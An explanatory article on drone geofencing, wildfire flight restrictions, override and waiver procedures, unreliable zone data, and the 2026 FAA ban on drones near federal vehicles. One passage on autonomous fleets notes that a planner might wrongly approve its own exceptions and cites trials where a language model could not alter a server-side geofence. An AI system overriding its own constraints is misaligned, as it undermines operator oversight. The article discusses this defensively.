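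NBC 7 reported 168 drone incursions over the Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles while DJI's blocks were still in place. The blocks didn't stop everyone, but we can't tell from this count how many other flights they prevented.

Figures from Los Angeles conflict on whether incursions became more frequent after DJI ended its blocks. The Forest Service counted 184 incursions at the two fires, so if its count is comparable with the 168 recorded before the blocks ended, only 16 came afterward. HeliOps reports more than 48 incursions in the first seven days of the Palisades Fire and more than 500 over 24 days. By those figures, the rate rose from about 7 a day to about 27 a day, starting almost exactly when the blocks ended. But the task force's new detection equipment could explain the whole rise, and the agencies may have counted different things.

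Incursions over the rest of 2025 seem to count against DJI's decision, but they aren't conclusive. If the 18 incursions cited in the May warning and the interagency total of 53 come from the same count, 35 occurred in the months after the warning, when many DJI drones no longer had the block. That is more than in the 2024 season up to mid-September. More fires near towns or more reporting could also explain the increase, and the counts don't show which drones were made by DJI.

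DJI says that the European change produced "no evidence of increased risk", but it gave no data. Because DJI made the change in stages across Europe, researchers could compare incidents in Germany or France with those in countries that kept the blocks until 2025. DJI's own records would be even more useful if they show how often its drones refused to take off in a TFR and how many pilots then unlocked the zone. Researchers could compare those figures with how many pilots saw a warning and flew anyway after the change.

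### Weighing a block against a warning

Blocking entry stops careless and clueless pilots more reliably than a warning does. A warning may be enough for a pilot who forgot to check, but a curious one can dismiss it. Pilots in cities may also get used to dismissing alerts because so much urban airspace is controlled.

DJI's old system had an intermediate option, the self-unlocking zone, and much of the public argument overlooked it. The three designs would handle common situations roughly as follows:

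| Situation | Block that only the manufacturer can lift | Block that the pilot can lift | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot has never heard of TFRs | The drone stops | The drone stops, and the pilot must take a deliberate step to continue | The pilot sees an alert and may continue |
| The pilot knows about the zone and wants to film the fire | The drone stops, unless the pilot gets around the block | The pilot can unlock it dishonestly, using a verified account | The pilot continues |
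| A fire crew has permission to fly | The crew waits for the manufacturer | The crew unlocks the drone, if it has internet access or did so beforehand | The crew continues |
| The map shows a zone that doesn't exist | The pilot waits for the manufacturer | The pilot loses a little time | The pilot can check and continue |
| The drone never received the zone | Nothing happens | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

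The condition in the last row limits all three designs. Connecting more drones to live data would probably prevent some incursions whichever design a manufacturer chose, but none of the designs helps at a fire that has no TFR.

For hobby drones near wildfires, a block that the pilot can lift seems the best compromise. It interrupts a pilot who didn't know about the zone, and lifting it takes an authorized crew much less time than applying to DJI. But unlocking in the field needs an internet connection, which may be missing in a disaster area. A crew can reduce this risk by unlocking before it sets out, which DJI allowed for up to three days. The unlock can also break, as the 2017 fault showed. Manufacturers could let a failed unlock fall back to a warning, although that would weaken the block for everyone else.

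### China's mandatory standard

China has made electronic fences a legal requirement for drones. Its first mandatory national standard for civil drones, GB 42590-2023, took effect on June 1, 2024, and covers 17 areas, including electronic fences and remote identification, according to Xinhua's *China publishes first mandatory national standard for civil drone industry* (2023). It applies to micro, light and small drones but not to model aircraft. Makers of the drones it covers don't need an airworthiness permit, but the drones must meet the mandatory standards, according to China Justice Observer.

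China's electronic fence requirement doesn't by itself establish that drones must be blocked from entering a zone, because an electronic fence could either stop the drone or only alert the pilot. The requirement does go further than the FAA, which requires no geofence, and the EU rules, which DJI describes as requiring manufacturers to make zone data available to the user.

A newer rule clearly requires a block, though for a different purpose. Under standards described by Sixth Tone, a drone must prevent takeoff if its user identification system fails, and must respond automatically to a malfunction in flight, for instance by hovering, returning or landing. The standards take effect on May 1, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China announces two mandatory national standards for civil drones* (2025). Chinese regulators have therefore accepted that a drone may overrule its pilot. DJI gave up that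 approach in its export markets on the principle that the operator should stay in control.

China's experience does not clearly show whether mandatory fences work. Sixth Tone reports that persistent violations led the authorities to tighten the rules, while the number of registered drones nearly doubled in a year to more than 2.1 million at the end of 2024. Without a count of violations before and after June 2024, it is unclear whether the fence requirement reduced the rate of violations.

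### Drones with no pilot to warn

A warning works only if somebody sees it in time to act, and a supervisor watching several autonomous drones may not. The software should therefore stop these drones at the boundary by default and notify the supervisor afterwards.

DJI's case against blocking is much weaker for autonomous fleets, because the operator can set the block itself. It can load official FAA data, correct errors without applying to a manufacturer, and decide which of its staff may lift the block. It also keeps the legal responsibility that DJI wanted operators to have. A fire department would still need a way to get its autonomous drone past the block, which it should arrange in advance.

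## Who may override a restriction, and how?

A fire department that wants to fly a drone inside a closed area may need both legal permission from the authority that controls the zone and an unlock from the drone's manufacturer to get past a blocking geofence. An operator can have either one without the other. Under DJI's old system, a pilot with instant FAA approval might still have had to wait for an unlock, while a sightseer could unlock a wildfire zone without legal permission to fly there.

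DJI stopped blocking flights in the US in January 2025, so American pilots of its drones now generally need only legal permission, which the drone's software doesn't check.

### Working for the official in charge

The most direct way for any aircraft to enter a disaster TFR is to take part in the relief work under the direction of the official in charge at the scene. The FAA's *Chapter 20. Temporary Flight Restrictions (TFRs)*, part of its orders to staff, sets no application form or waiting time for this route, so the official could bring in a drone crew with a radio call. A volunteer who maps a fire unasked and emails the pictures to the fire crew doesn't qualify, because the official isn't directing the flight.

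The on-scene coordinator's approval also matters for exceptions that look automatic. Section 91.137 allows aircraft on an approved instrument flight plan into a wildfire TFR, but the order directs controllers to route them around it unless the coordinator has approved the flight.

The list of exceptions can change during a fire. NIFC's *Updated Process for Prescribed Fire (RX) Temporary Flight Restrictions (TFRs)* (2026) describes new FAA direction that places TFRs for prescribed burns, which crews light on purpose to clear fuel, under the strictest paragraph of the section. That paragraph admits only relief aircraft. Wildfire TFRs stay under the paragraph that also admits police and, on conditions, news crews. If a burn escapes and becomes a wildfire, staff cancel the original TFR, and a wildfire TFR in its place would admit more kinds of aircraft. Software that stores exceptions should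 therefore recalculate them whenever the FAA replaces the notice.

### Urgent requests to the FAA

Power companies, insurers and news organizations may have urgent reasons to fly near a disaster without working for the official in charge. They can apply through the FAA's Special Governmental Interest (SGI) process, which FAA's *Emergency Situations* also opens to firefighting, search and rescue, and law enforcement. It works as follows:

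1. The operator checks that it qualifies. According to FAA's *Section 5. Coordination*, it must already hold an FAA certificate of waiver or authorization or comply with Part 107, the rules for small drones. The normal approval process must be too slow for the job. A government body must fly or sponsor the flight, which must directly support an active emergency response or another critical public good.
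2. A private operator gets the support of a government body that is taking part in the response.
3. The operator files the request on a federal website or through an app, and telephones the FAA's System Operations Support Center if the flight is urgent.
4. The center's staff check the criteria, decide what conditions the flight needs and coordinate with the air traffic facilities affected.
5. If they approve, the FAA amends the operator's existing certificate. If they refuse, the operator may revise the request but has no permission to fly.

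The form requires the pilot's name and telephone number, the drone's serial number, the nature of the emergency, and the hours, maximum height and area of the flight. Aloft's *SGI Waiver Process* offers the form to the company's enterprise customers.

The FAA may approve a flight within the pilot's line of sight in minutes. A flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) takes longer because the agency will typically set up a temporary flight restriction (TFR) to protect it. The FAA gives no figure for the wait, but it should still be much shorter than on the ordinary route. DroneXL (2026) reported that North Dakota had cut the wait for a routine BVLOS waiver from months to 23 days by giving operators a shared radar network.

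When a request comes through an app, the FAA also requires the app to send the form at least 15 minutes before the flight between 6 a.m. and midnight Eastern time, and at least 30 minutes before it overnight. Midnight Eastern is 9 p.m. in California, so a crew at an evening fire near Los Angeles may already need to give 30 minutes' notice. The FAA does not promise an answer within these notice periods. In *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, Zoldi reports that FAA officials have told public safety agencies the new request portal is monitored by staff around the clock. The officials also said agencies should set up their accounts before an emergency.

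The order's review steps do not include calling the fire's commander. The center's staff may call anyway, but an operator with an SGI approval should still phone the number in the NOTAM, because a tanker pilot can't tell an approved drone from a sightseer's.

For a planned event, the FAA can settle exceptions in advance. Its 2026 World Cup restrictions around team hotels and training camps included a written exemption for qualifying public safety flights, according to DRONERESPONDERS, an organization for emergency services that use drones. Other World Cup restrictions allowed drones that the support center had approved before the TFR took effect (sUAS News, *FAA Announces Strict Airspace Restrictions for FIFA World Cup 2026*, 2026). Nobody can get advance approval to fly in a TFR for a wildfire that started an hour ago, but the FAA could write a similar public safety exemption into the notice.

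### Automated approval does not cover TFRs

LAANC automatically approves flights in controlled airspace up to a height that FAA staff set in advance for each square of a map. Under the FAA's *Chapter 12. National Programs*, an air traffic manager decides on requests to fly higher, up to 400 feet. In 2023 the FAA aimed to answer these requests in under 30 days but warned that they could take up to 90.

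None of these approvals permits flight in a temporary flight restriction (TFR). The FAA's *UAS Data Exchange (LAANC)* explains that LAANC provides only airspace authorizations and that pilots must still obey all other restrictions.

The same page is confusing, though, because it also lists TFRs among the data that LAANC checks requests against. The FAA's rules for the companies that supply LAANC require only a weak check. Their apps must display TFRs and advise the pilot, but they may approve a request inside a TFR and may leave an earlier approval standing when a new TFR covers the same place. A pilot could therefore get approval in the morning, still see it listed in the app in the afternoon, and be flying illegally because a new TFR had taken effect.

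A Dallas pilot received LAANC approval to fly along a trail that passed through a temporary flight restriction that had been in place for years (Xitor, in *LAANC Approval in TFR area OK?*). The notice allowed flights that air traffic control had authorized, and the pilot reasoned that a LAANC approval counted. Another forum member replied that it didn't, because LAANC covers controlled airspace and the notice required approval from regional air traffic control.

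The wording the FAA requires for B4UFLY could encourage the same mistake. In an active TFR, the app must warn that pilots need permission from "the appropriate authority" and, where applicable, link to LAANC.

The FAA already makes LAANC suppliers block requests over the center of Washington and certain national security sites, so the suppliers could block requests inside TFRs too. But a complete block could hinder a fire crew that has permission to enter the TFR and also needs approval for the controlled airspace around it. It would be better if the app required pilots in a TFR to state what other permission they hold before it approved anything.

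### How DJI's unlock worked

The self-unlock covered most wildfire TFRs. The pilot selected the zone and drone model, entered the serial number and verified their identity with just a credit card or text message, according to the retailer Drone Nerds. The unlock lasted three days by default.

For a Restricted Zone, or for a longer period, the pilot needed a custom unlock. heliguy's *How to unlock GEO zones on your DJI Drone*, a guide from another retailer, describes the procedure:

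1. The pilot registered as an individual, an organization or a government body.
2. The pilot chose the drones and accounts to cover, and drew a circle or polygon on a map or typed in coordinates.
3. The pilot uploaded documents from the authority in control of the area.
4. DJI's staff reviewed the request and issued a license.
5. The pilot imported the license into the drone through the app.

DJI's unlocking website wanted longitude before latitude, the reverse of a NOTAM, so a crew copying coordinates between them could easily get them wrong. DJI (2018) said in July of that year that it handled most requests within 30 minutes and had staff working around the clock. According to DJI's forum, an unlock could last up to one year. heliguy gives a limit of one year for individuals and three for verified organizations.

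Approval alone didn't unlock the drone. The pilot also needed an internet connection to import the license, and each license applied to particular aircraft, which DJI's developer documentation identifies by serial number. A crew that had approval but hadn't imported the license before losing signal would still have had a locked drone.

Fire and police departments could avoid most of this through DJI's Qualified Entities Program, described on DJI's website in *QEP* (Singh, 2021). The program unlocked a department's drones nationwide for at least five years. To apply, a North American department sent a letter on its letterhead, its chief pilot's certificate and a spreadsheet of drone serial numbers. Approval took 24 to 74 hours in the US and Canada and up to ten working days in Europe.

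The program could still fail during an emergency. A repaired drone would probably have a new serial number, which the department had to send to DJI. If two officers used different DJI accounts with the same drone, each had to download the certificate separately. Departments had to test the unlock in advance, just as they have to set up their FAA accounts in advance.

| Route | Who decides | Published time | Does it permit flight in a TFR? |
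|---|---|---|---|
| Work for the official in charge | That official | None | Yes |
| SGI approval | FAA support center | Minutes within line of sight, longer beyond it | Yes, on the terms of the approval |
| LAANC, up to the preset height | Software, within limits set by FAA staff | Near real time | No |
| LAANC, above the preset height | Air traffic manager | Under 30 days as a goal, up to 90 | No |
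| DJI self-unlock | The pilot | None | No, it only lifts the geofence |
| DJI custom unlock | DJI's staff | Most within 30 minutes in 2018 | No, it only lifts the geofence |
| DJI's program for responders | DJI's staff | 24 to 74 hours in the US and Canada | No, it only lifts the geofence |

DJI's unlock system is probably little used now that DJI (2025) has replaced blocks with warnings in its remaining international markets. DroneDJ (2025) reported that agricultural drones would get the same change in firmware updates from December. heliguy now tells customers that they only have to tick a box on the screen. Blocks may remain in mainland China and on drones that haven't been updated. If DJI closed its unlock service in early 2026 as planned, an owner whose drone still blocks flights will have to update it rather than apply for an unlock.

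In *No More GEO Fence lockout*, a 2025 forum discussion, a pilot in the US reported that one drone would not climb above 200 feet, and warned that unlocks still active from the old system could limit a drone to the unlocks' preset height.

### Too slow and too easy

DJI required proof of legal permission for a custom unlock, so a crew couldn't apply to the FAA and DJI at the same time. If the FAA took 15 minutes and DJI then took 30, the drone stayed on the ground for 45 minutes. At most wildfires, crews could use the self-unlock and avoid the wait for DJI.

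The evidence of harm to responders is fairly general and comes mostly from DJI's staff, who described frequent delays but were also defending the company's decision to drop its blocks. Still, Colorado's template letter for fire and police departments suggests the problem was common enough for a state agency to help.

The self-unlock had the opposite fault, because a credit card shows who the pilot is, or at least who owns the card, but not that anybody has given the pilot permission to fly over a fire. DJI has published no figures on how many pilots unlocked a TFR without legal permission. The program for responders checked the department thoroughly but not each flight. In its terms, a copy of which is held by the city of Everett, Washington, DJI promised to remove all of its geofencing limits in the US, so a trained officer who misread a map would not have been blocked.

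### What a sound override needs

These faults suggest that a better system should verify the requester's role as well as their identity, for instance by checking with the fire department that the pilot works for it. The requester should also state a purpose, so that whoever decides can compare it with the exceptions for that particular zone. DJI's self-unlock identified the pilot but did not verify their role or require a stated purpose.

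An override should cover only the area, heights and hours that the job needs. In waiver instructions released under freedom of information law, the FAA (2025) tells its staff to specify all three and to limit a waiver to what the operation requires. The permission should expire automatically on the drone, so that nobody has to remember to cancel it. The five-year unlock was convenient, but it would be sounder for a department to register its drones for five years and activate the unlock for one incident at a time.

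Every override needs a record of who asked, who approved it and on what terms, which investigators can later use as evidence. LAANC gives each request a 12-character code that identifies the supplier, the operation and the individual authorization. The record is less certain at a fire. The FAA's order directs control centers to log who requested the TFR, why and for how long, but its list of entries doesn't include the drones that the official in charge lets in.

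Override procedures must also cover requests that get no answer, which LAANC treats as unapproved. Under the 2023 version of the FAA's supplier rules, an automatic approval is incomplete until the FAA's system confirms it. A request waiting for a manager's decision lapses 24 hours before the flight under those rules, and three hours before it under the FAA's order. If the whole system fails, approvals already issued remain valid unless the supplier or the FAA tells the pilot otherwise.

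If an unanswered request to enter a zone counts as a refusal, a hobbyist loses an afternoon's flying, but a person whom a search team is trying to find could die. I still think it should count as a refusal at a wildfire, because one unexpected drone can ground every aircraft. The authority then has to staff a telephone line day and night and approve likely responders beforehand. The FAA's Special Governmental Interest (SGI) process does both to some extent.

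The authority also needs a way to withdraw an override. Air traffic staff can rescind a LAANC approval before the flight starts, and the pilot must acknowledge the message. Once the drone is in the air, staff have to telephone the pilot, who must stay reachable throughout the flight.

### Fleets that file their own requests

An autonomous fleet's software could apply these rules more consistently than a person. It already stores each drone's serial number, route and schedule, so it could fill in most of the SGI form in seconds. People would still have to find a government sponsor and make the telephone call. A company carrying medicine for a county's emergency service might qualify, but one delivering shopping would not. Most fleet flights are BVLOS, so they would face the longer wait.

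LAANC's filters would be another obstacle. The 2023 rules require suppliers to block a new operation if the same operator, identified by name and telephone number, already has five that overlap with it in time. They must also block any flight area more than ten nautical miles across. These limits sensibly protect against spam from a single pilot, but a company with 50 drones in the air would soon reach them.

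While a request is pending, the fleet should behave as if the FAA had refused it. A drone outside the zone should stay outside, and a drone already inside should land or leave, following the rule its operator chose beforehand. Otherwise the software could keep a drone over a fire by filing a request.

An approved drone must also leave the zone before its permission ends. A drone 3 kilometers from the edge, flying at 15 meters per second, needs 200 seconds to leave. If its permission expires at 3 p.m., it must turn back before 2:56:40, or earlier against a headwind. The drone should store the expiry time on board so that it leaves on schedule even if it loses its data link.

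Software can reasonably approve some requests. LAANC approves thousands without a person reviewing each one, but people at the FAA set the height limits in advance, and the FAA's system, not the pilot's, gives the final confirmation. A fleet that approved its own exceptions would have neither safeguard. The planner would both look for a shorter route and decide whether the reason for an exception was good enough, and it could repeat one mistake across every drone in the fleet. The override check should therefore run outside the planner, as in Ramos Silva and Burke's trials, where a language model couldn't alter the geofence on the server.

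The difficult case is a search drone that has lost its link and detects a person just inside a closed area. Under this rule it would not enter, and the person might wait longer for help. An incident commander can reduce that risk by approving a search area somewhat larger than the team expects to need. I wouldn't let the drone extend the search area itself, because it can't check whether a helicopter is already on its way to the same person.

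## What if the zone data are wrong, late or secret?

A drone can follow every rule described so far and still enter a closed area because its zone data are wrong. The data may include a zone that doesn't exist, omit a real one, give the wrong shape or times, be out of date, or be forged. The drone's estimate of its own position may also be wrong. Sometimes a zone's location isn't published at all. In January 2026, the FAA banned drones near federal security vehicles without publishing where the vehicles were.

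### How zone records go wrong

Zones can stay on the map after the FAA has ended them. On April 15, 2026, the agency replaced its ban on drones near federal vehicles with a milder notice. DroneXL (2026) found the new notice through the FAA's NOTAM search while the public TFR map and the FAA's page of drone notices still listed the ban as active. A drone that took its zones from the map would still have followed the old ban. Cases where the data include a zone that never existed are harder to document. The closest examples are the airport zones in DJI's old system that didn't match FAA data.

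Software can't filter out expired records by age, because some restrictions last for years. An FAA list published around January 2020 included a restriction over Dallas issued in 2009 and two over Disney parks issued in 2014. The list carried a warning that it might be incomplete.

Missing zones are more dangerous. According to the FAA, the zones that dropped off its TFR website when it changed its NOTAM system in April 2026 included some "Special Security Instructions". The FAA had used that category for the vehicle ban. Other zones have no drawing. An FAA guide to one of its map displays describes a list of "Un-Mapable TFRs", and the FAA shows a graphic on its public site only "if a TFR shape is available". Software that downloads only the shapes will skip these notices without warning, so it should also list them for a person to read.

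The FAA has long known that its TFR map does not always match the text. In 2016 a committee found that the graphical TFR website could not show every graphic and recommended closing it, according to *Committee submits recommendations on TFR notams to FAA* by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. AOPA complained of display errors on the map from June 2017 and worried most about wildfire zones the FAA had closed at short notice. It asked the agency to warn users of the errors instead of relying on disclaimers, according to its article *FAA says online TFR map page errors fixed*.

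Times are easy to misread too. The vehicle ban ended at "2710291430", which means 14:30 universal time on October 29, 2027. Two trade articles reported that the ban had no end date. Software that read the figure as Los Angeles time would put the end seven hours late.

Forged zones seem hypothetical so far, since no case is widely known. A forger could invent a zone to keep drones away from a place, or send a false cancellation to let them into a real one. The false cancellation would do more harm at a wildfire, so software should require stronger proof to delete a zone than to add one. A digital signature would let the software check that the FAA issued the record and that nobody has altered it. California's emergency messages to driverless cars raise the same problem of proving who sent them.

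A drone with correct zone data can still enter a zone if it is wrong about its own position. If jamming or false satellite signals shift its reported position by 500 meters, the drone can pass every geofence test while flying inside the zone. Software can compare the satellite position with an estimate from the drone's motion sensors or cameras, and widen the margin when they disagree. If the two estimates differ by 200 meters, the 57.5-meter margin calculated earlier should grow to about 250 meters.

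### When the notice system fails

An outage in the notice system affects every zone at once. The system failed in January 2023 because of an accidental file deletion, according to Flying's *DOT Completes Phase 1 of NOTAM System Overhaul*, and the FAA held morning departures for 90 minutes, NBAA says. It failed again in early February 2025, and a hardware fault took it down for more than three hours on March 22 (Reuters' *US FAA pilot safety messaging system resumes operations after outage* (2025)).

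The FAA has since retired that system, but its replacement still depends on other networks. On November 13, 2026, the FAA stopped departures nationwide for about five hours. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) traced the failure to an update of the network that connects the air traffic control system. CBS did not report a NOTAM failure, but the stop shows that outages can still happen with a newer notice system in place.

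Software can detect an outage if every update carries a time stamp, as European rules require. When the FAA's list is unavailable, AvnWx.com, a map site for pilots, keeps showing its latest data, adds a warning symbol and tells pilots to check with a briefer, according to its page *Temporary Flight Restrictions*. That is sensible for human readers, but the operator of an autonomous drone must decide in advance how old the data may get.

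### When to obey a doubtful record

Suppose a record shows a zone across a drone's route, and the operator can't tell whether the record is correct. Let p be the probability that the record is false, E the harm from entering a real zone, and R the harm from needlessly refusing to enter, such as a late parcel.

If the drone obeys, it loses R whenever the record is false, which costs pR on average. If it ignores the record, it causes the loss E whenever the zone is real, which costs (1 − p)E on average. Obeying is better while

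pR < (1 − p)E, which is the same as p < E / (E + R).

If E is 100 times R, the limit is 100/101, or about 99 percent, so the drone should obey a record even when it is probably false.

The ratio of 100 is plausible for a delivery drone near a wildfire. If one entry in a hundred cost $147,000, the restitution for the Palisades collision, and the rest cost nothing, E would be $1,470, about 100 times the $15 lost on a late delivery. This estimate leaves out the cost of grounding aircraft, which happens far more often than a collision.

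| Cost of entering compared with cost of refusing | Obey a doubtful record if the chance that it is false is below | Fly with no record if the chance of an unlisted zone is below |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 17% | 83% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 91% | 9% |
| 100 times | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The top row could describe a drone carrying urgent medicine. If there were a 20 percent chance that the record was false, the formula would send this drone into a zone that was probably real. I wouldn't let software act on that result, because the formula leaves out the law and the operator may not know what is flying inside the zone. The result does show that such a drone needs a quick answer from the official in charge.

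Checking a zone is often better than immediately obeying or ignoring it. Suppose obeying a false zone costs $15 (R), entering a real one costs $1,500 (E), and the chance that the zone is false is 20 percent (p). Obeying then costs $3 on average and ignoring costs $1,200, while hovering outside the zone for a minute to compare the map with the NOTAM text costs a few cents. On April 15, that comparison would have shown that the FAA had replaced the vehicle ban. If the check gives no answer, the drone should obey the zone.

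Operators shouldn't set R and E by themselves, because a company bears all of R while fire crews and residents bear most of E. A company that counted only its own likely fines might treat E as equal to R, and then ignore any record that was more likely false than true. A fixed rule that requires operators to obey each published zone until the FAA's own text cancels it is safer.

### When there is no record, or only an old one

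The first formula doesn't apply when a zone is missing from the data, because there is no record to obey or ignore. The operator instead has to estimate q, the chance that an unlisted zone lies across the route. The expected loss is qE from flying and (1 − q)R from staying on the ground, so flying is better when q is below R / (E + R). If E is 100 times R, that limit is about 1 percent.

A drone that refused to fly whenever its map showed no zones would almost never take off. With a fresh and reliable feed, there is normally only a tiny chance, q, that a zone lies across the route when the map shows none, but q grows while the feed is down. If a new zone appears across the route once every H hours on average, then t hours after the last update q is roughly t / H, as long as t is much smaller than H.

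On a quiet route with one new zone every 1,000 hours, q reaches 1 percent after about 10 hours. During a week of fires with one new zone every 20 hours, it reaches 1 percent after 12 minutes. These rates are invented, but an operator could calculate real ones from past TFRs. The outage of March 2025 would have been acceptable on the first route and far too long on the second. So a fixed limit such as "data no older than one hour" is too strict on some days and too loose on others.

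During an outage, the drone should keep avoiding the zones it has stored, even after their published end times, because fire closures often last longer than first announced. If its data get too old while it is in the air, it should land at a prepared site outside all of those zones.

### The zones around federal vehicles

Moving zones existed before the 2026 ban. The FAA has long closed airspace around naval ships and presidential motorcades, and can also close it around shipments of nuclear material, according to Savino, in *FAA Replaces Controversial Roving Drone TFR NOTAM After Legal Challenge*. A drone pilot can see a warship and knows it will stay on the water. The FAA publishes motorcade restrictions before the trip, though sometimes with little warning.

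The notice in force before the ban, FDC 5/6378 of October 25, 2025, covered facilities and moving assets of the Defense and Energy departments. *Brief of American Civil Liberties Union Foundation* (2026), a court filing by civil liberties and press groups, quotes the notice as having only "strongly advised" drone pilots to stay 3,000 feet away to the side and 1,000 feet above, though Savino describes it as a prohibition.

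On January 16, 2026, the FAA replaced it with FDC 6/4375, which kept the same distances but prohibited all drone flights within them. The new notice also covered facilities and "mobile assets" of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), including vehicle convoys. DHS includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose agents were then making mass arrests in Minneapolis. The FAA classified the airspace as national defense airspace and threatened violators with criminal charges, civil penalties and loss of their certificates. It also warned that agencies could seize or destroy drones they considered a credible threat.

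Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Petition for Review of an Order of the Federal Aviation Administration* (2026) reproduces the full notice, which gives no vehicle positions. The notice refers operators to an FAA website where contacts for particular assets "may be available", and to the FAA's support center if they can't reach an agency. The FAA also conceded that advance instructions might not be feasible for every asset, and told operators to exercise caution. Read strictly, the notice banned flights in places that the FAA admitted it might not identify.

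Each zone covered about one square mile and moved with its vehicle. A drone could legally hover 4,000 feet from a vehicle. If the vehicle drove straight toward it at 30 miles an hour, the edge of the zone would reach the drone in 23 seconds, but landing from 400 feet at an ordinary speed takes about 40 seconds. The drone couldn't climb out either, because the zone extended well above the usual 400-foot limit.

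Brandon Youngblood, a counter-drone specialist, wrote that the notice had "essentially just shut down Minneapolis" (DroneXL, 2026). He probably wasn't exaggerating much. The city covers less than 60 square miles, so about 70 vehicles spread evenly across it would have closed all of it. The groups behind the ACLU brief say that DHS sent more than 3,000 agents to Minneapolis, but nobody has published the number of vehicles.

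### The security case

The FAA gave no reason for the ban in the notice. It later filed a court declaration in which an employee, Travis Fiebelkorn, said the ban was meant to protect the "flying public" by warning drone operators away from the vehicles. He also referred to the June 2025 executive order on drone threats. According to the ACLU brief, the official record is four pages long and contains the notice and one email thread in which FAA officials discuss strengthening the restrictions. The brief comes from opponents of the ban, but the court can easily check the record's length.

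Savino gives a better argument than the FAA did. The Justice Department has told Congress several times since 2022 that moving federal operations lack protection from drones. US Marshals transport dangerous prisoners, including cartel leaders, and an attacker could use a drone to interfere. The Marshals belong to the Justice Department, but the January ban covered only the vehicles of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The notice merely advised caution around Justice Department vehicles, although that department had the clearest documented need for protection.

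A secret zone does little against a determined attacker, who already intends to break the law. It may still help agents by giving them grounds to stop a suspicious drone before the operator's intentions are clear. But under statutes cited in the notice, they could already act against drones that posed a credible threat.

### The objections

On January 28, lawyers for more than 20 news organizations and associations, including The New York Times, The Washington Post and Getty Images, asked the FAA to lift the ban. Tobin and Parsons (2026) wrote that ICE was using unmarked and often rented vehicles, so no pilot could tell whether a flight was legal. They argued that the government can't punish people without fair notice of what it forbids. They had also phoned and emailed the FAA several times without finding anyone who could approve a flight.

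They also argued, less convincingly, that the FAA had to name a hazard and give accredited reporters a way in, as section 91.137 requires for disaster zones. But the FAA issued the ban under section 99.7, a separate rule on security instructions.

*FAA NOTAM Bans Drone Flights Near Moving Federal Assets* (Magill, 2026) quotes Jay Stanley of the ACLU, who pointed out that a pilot could become liable just because border agents drove underneath the drone. Critics also suspected that the ban was meant to stop people filming immigration raids. They had a precedent from 2014, when the Associated Press obtained recordings indicating that the FAA had worked with police on a flight restriction over protests in Ferguson, Missouri, to keep the media out. The circumstances make the suspicion reasonable, but the court record doesn't prove it.

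Police drone operators had the same problem. Some departments launch drones in response to emergency calls and promise to reach the scene in about 90 seconds, which leaves no time to ask several federal agencies where their cars are. DroneXL's editor thought prosecutions for accidental entry unlikely because the authorities had shown restraint in enforcing similar zones around ships. But two days after the ban, the FAA began requiring staff to refer every known TFR violation to its lawyers, according to Savino. That rule isn't limited to vehicle zones, so an operator whose drone enters a wildfire TFR because the zone data arrived late could also be referred.

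Magill (2026), in *News Media Coalition Letter Challenges FAA’s Expansive NOTAM*, reported that the FAA answered the critics by advising pilots to check B4UFLY or the TFR website, land quickly and safely if they thought they might be in violation, and consider reporting a violation to NASA's aviation safety system. Checking was useless for this zone, because neither service showed the vehicles. Landing is reasonable for a pilot who notices a convoy, but a drone without that information would have no reason to land.

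### The court challenge and the replacement

Robert Levine, a photojournalist in Minneapolis, challenged the ban in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., on March 16, one day before the 60-day deadline. His lawyers argued that the ban was arbitrary, exceeded the FAA's powers, was too vague to obey, and violated the First Amendment when applied to newsgathering. On April 10 he asked the court to suspend the ban while it considered the case. His motion included internal messages in which FAA staff called the restriction "ambiguous" and acknowledged that any flight risked an accidental violation.

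Five days later the FAA issued FAA's *FDC 6/2824* (2026). The main differences were:

| | FDC 6/4375, January 16 | FDC 6/2824, April 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Drones prohibited | Operators "advised to avoid flying in proximity" |
| Distance | 3,000 feet to the side, 1,000 feet above | None |
| Agencies | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security | The same, plus Justice |
| FAA and criminal penalties | Threatened | Not mentioned |
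| Seizure or destruction of drones judged a threat | Possible | Possible |
| End | October 29, 2027 | None |

In *Journalist's lawsuit prompts FAA to abandon no fly zone near DHS vehicles* (2026), the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which represents Levine, called the change a direct response to the lawsuit. The timing supports this, but the lawsuit may be only part of the explanation. Vic Moss of the Drone Service Providers Alliance reported in March that the FAA had a revised notice ready and that another agency, widely thought to be DHS, was blocking it. The motion may have ended that delay.

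The current position is slightly unclear. The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *National Security NOTAM 6/3366* says that another notice, issued on April 16, replaced FDC 6/2824, sets no distances and doesn't cover moving vehicles. But the ACLU brief, filed in September, still names FDC 6/2824 as the replacement for the ban. One possible explanation is that the April 15 notice covered only vehicles and the next day's notice restored the advice about fixed sites. An operator should look up both numbers in the FAA's NOTAM search.

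Levine withdrew his request for a suspension on April 16 but kept the main case going, and it was still before the court on September 21 (Cope, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Must Vacate a Drone Flight Restriction That Criminalized Recording Immigration*). The groups supporting him say that the FAA could still punish flights made between January 16 and April 15 and could bring the ban back at any time. They compare the moving zones to the "floating buffer zones" around people entering abortion clinics, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1997 because speakers couldn't tell where they were allowed to stand. The FAA can point to a 2024 decision by another appeals court, which held that drone flight restrictions in Texas didn't trigger First Amendment scrutiny. The D.C. court doesn't have to follow that decision, and it could also dismiss the case as moot now that the ban is gone.

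### What a machine can do about a zone it can't look up

FDC 6/4375 had no boundary that software could calculate, so it couldn't be geofenced. Software that read the record as "nationwide" would have grounded every drone in the country, and software that skipped records without a shape would have ignored the ban. An operator could do better by applying the rule for unlisted zones and estimating the chance that a federal vehicle was within 3,000 feet of the route. With a limit of 1 percent, a drone could fly over most farmland but probably not over Minneapolis that January. The estimate would be rough, and complying this way would have ruled out most of the operator's city flights.

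Cameras wouldn't solve the problem. Software can't recognize an unmarked rental car as a federal vehicle, and even if it could, the drone would usually be inside the zone by then. A fleet that tracked suspected federal cars would also collect the information that the agencies wanted to hide.

An operator can still prepare for a call from an agency by publishing a telephone number that staff answer at all hours and programming its drones to leave or land when the agency asks. It can also record the notices it checked and the agencies it contacted. Moss urged pilots to create such a record by emailing the FAA's support center, hoping the emails would show DHS how unworkable the ban was.

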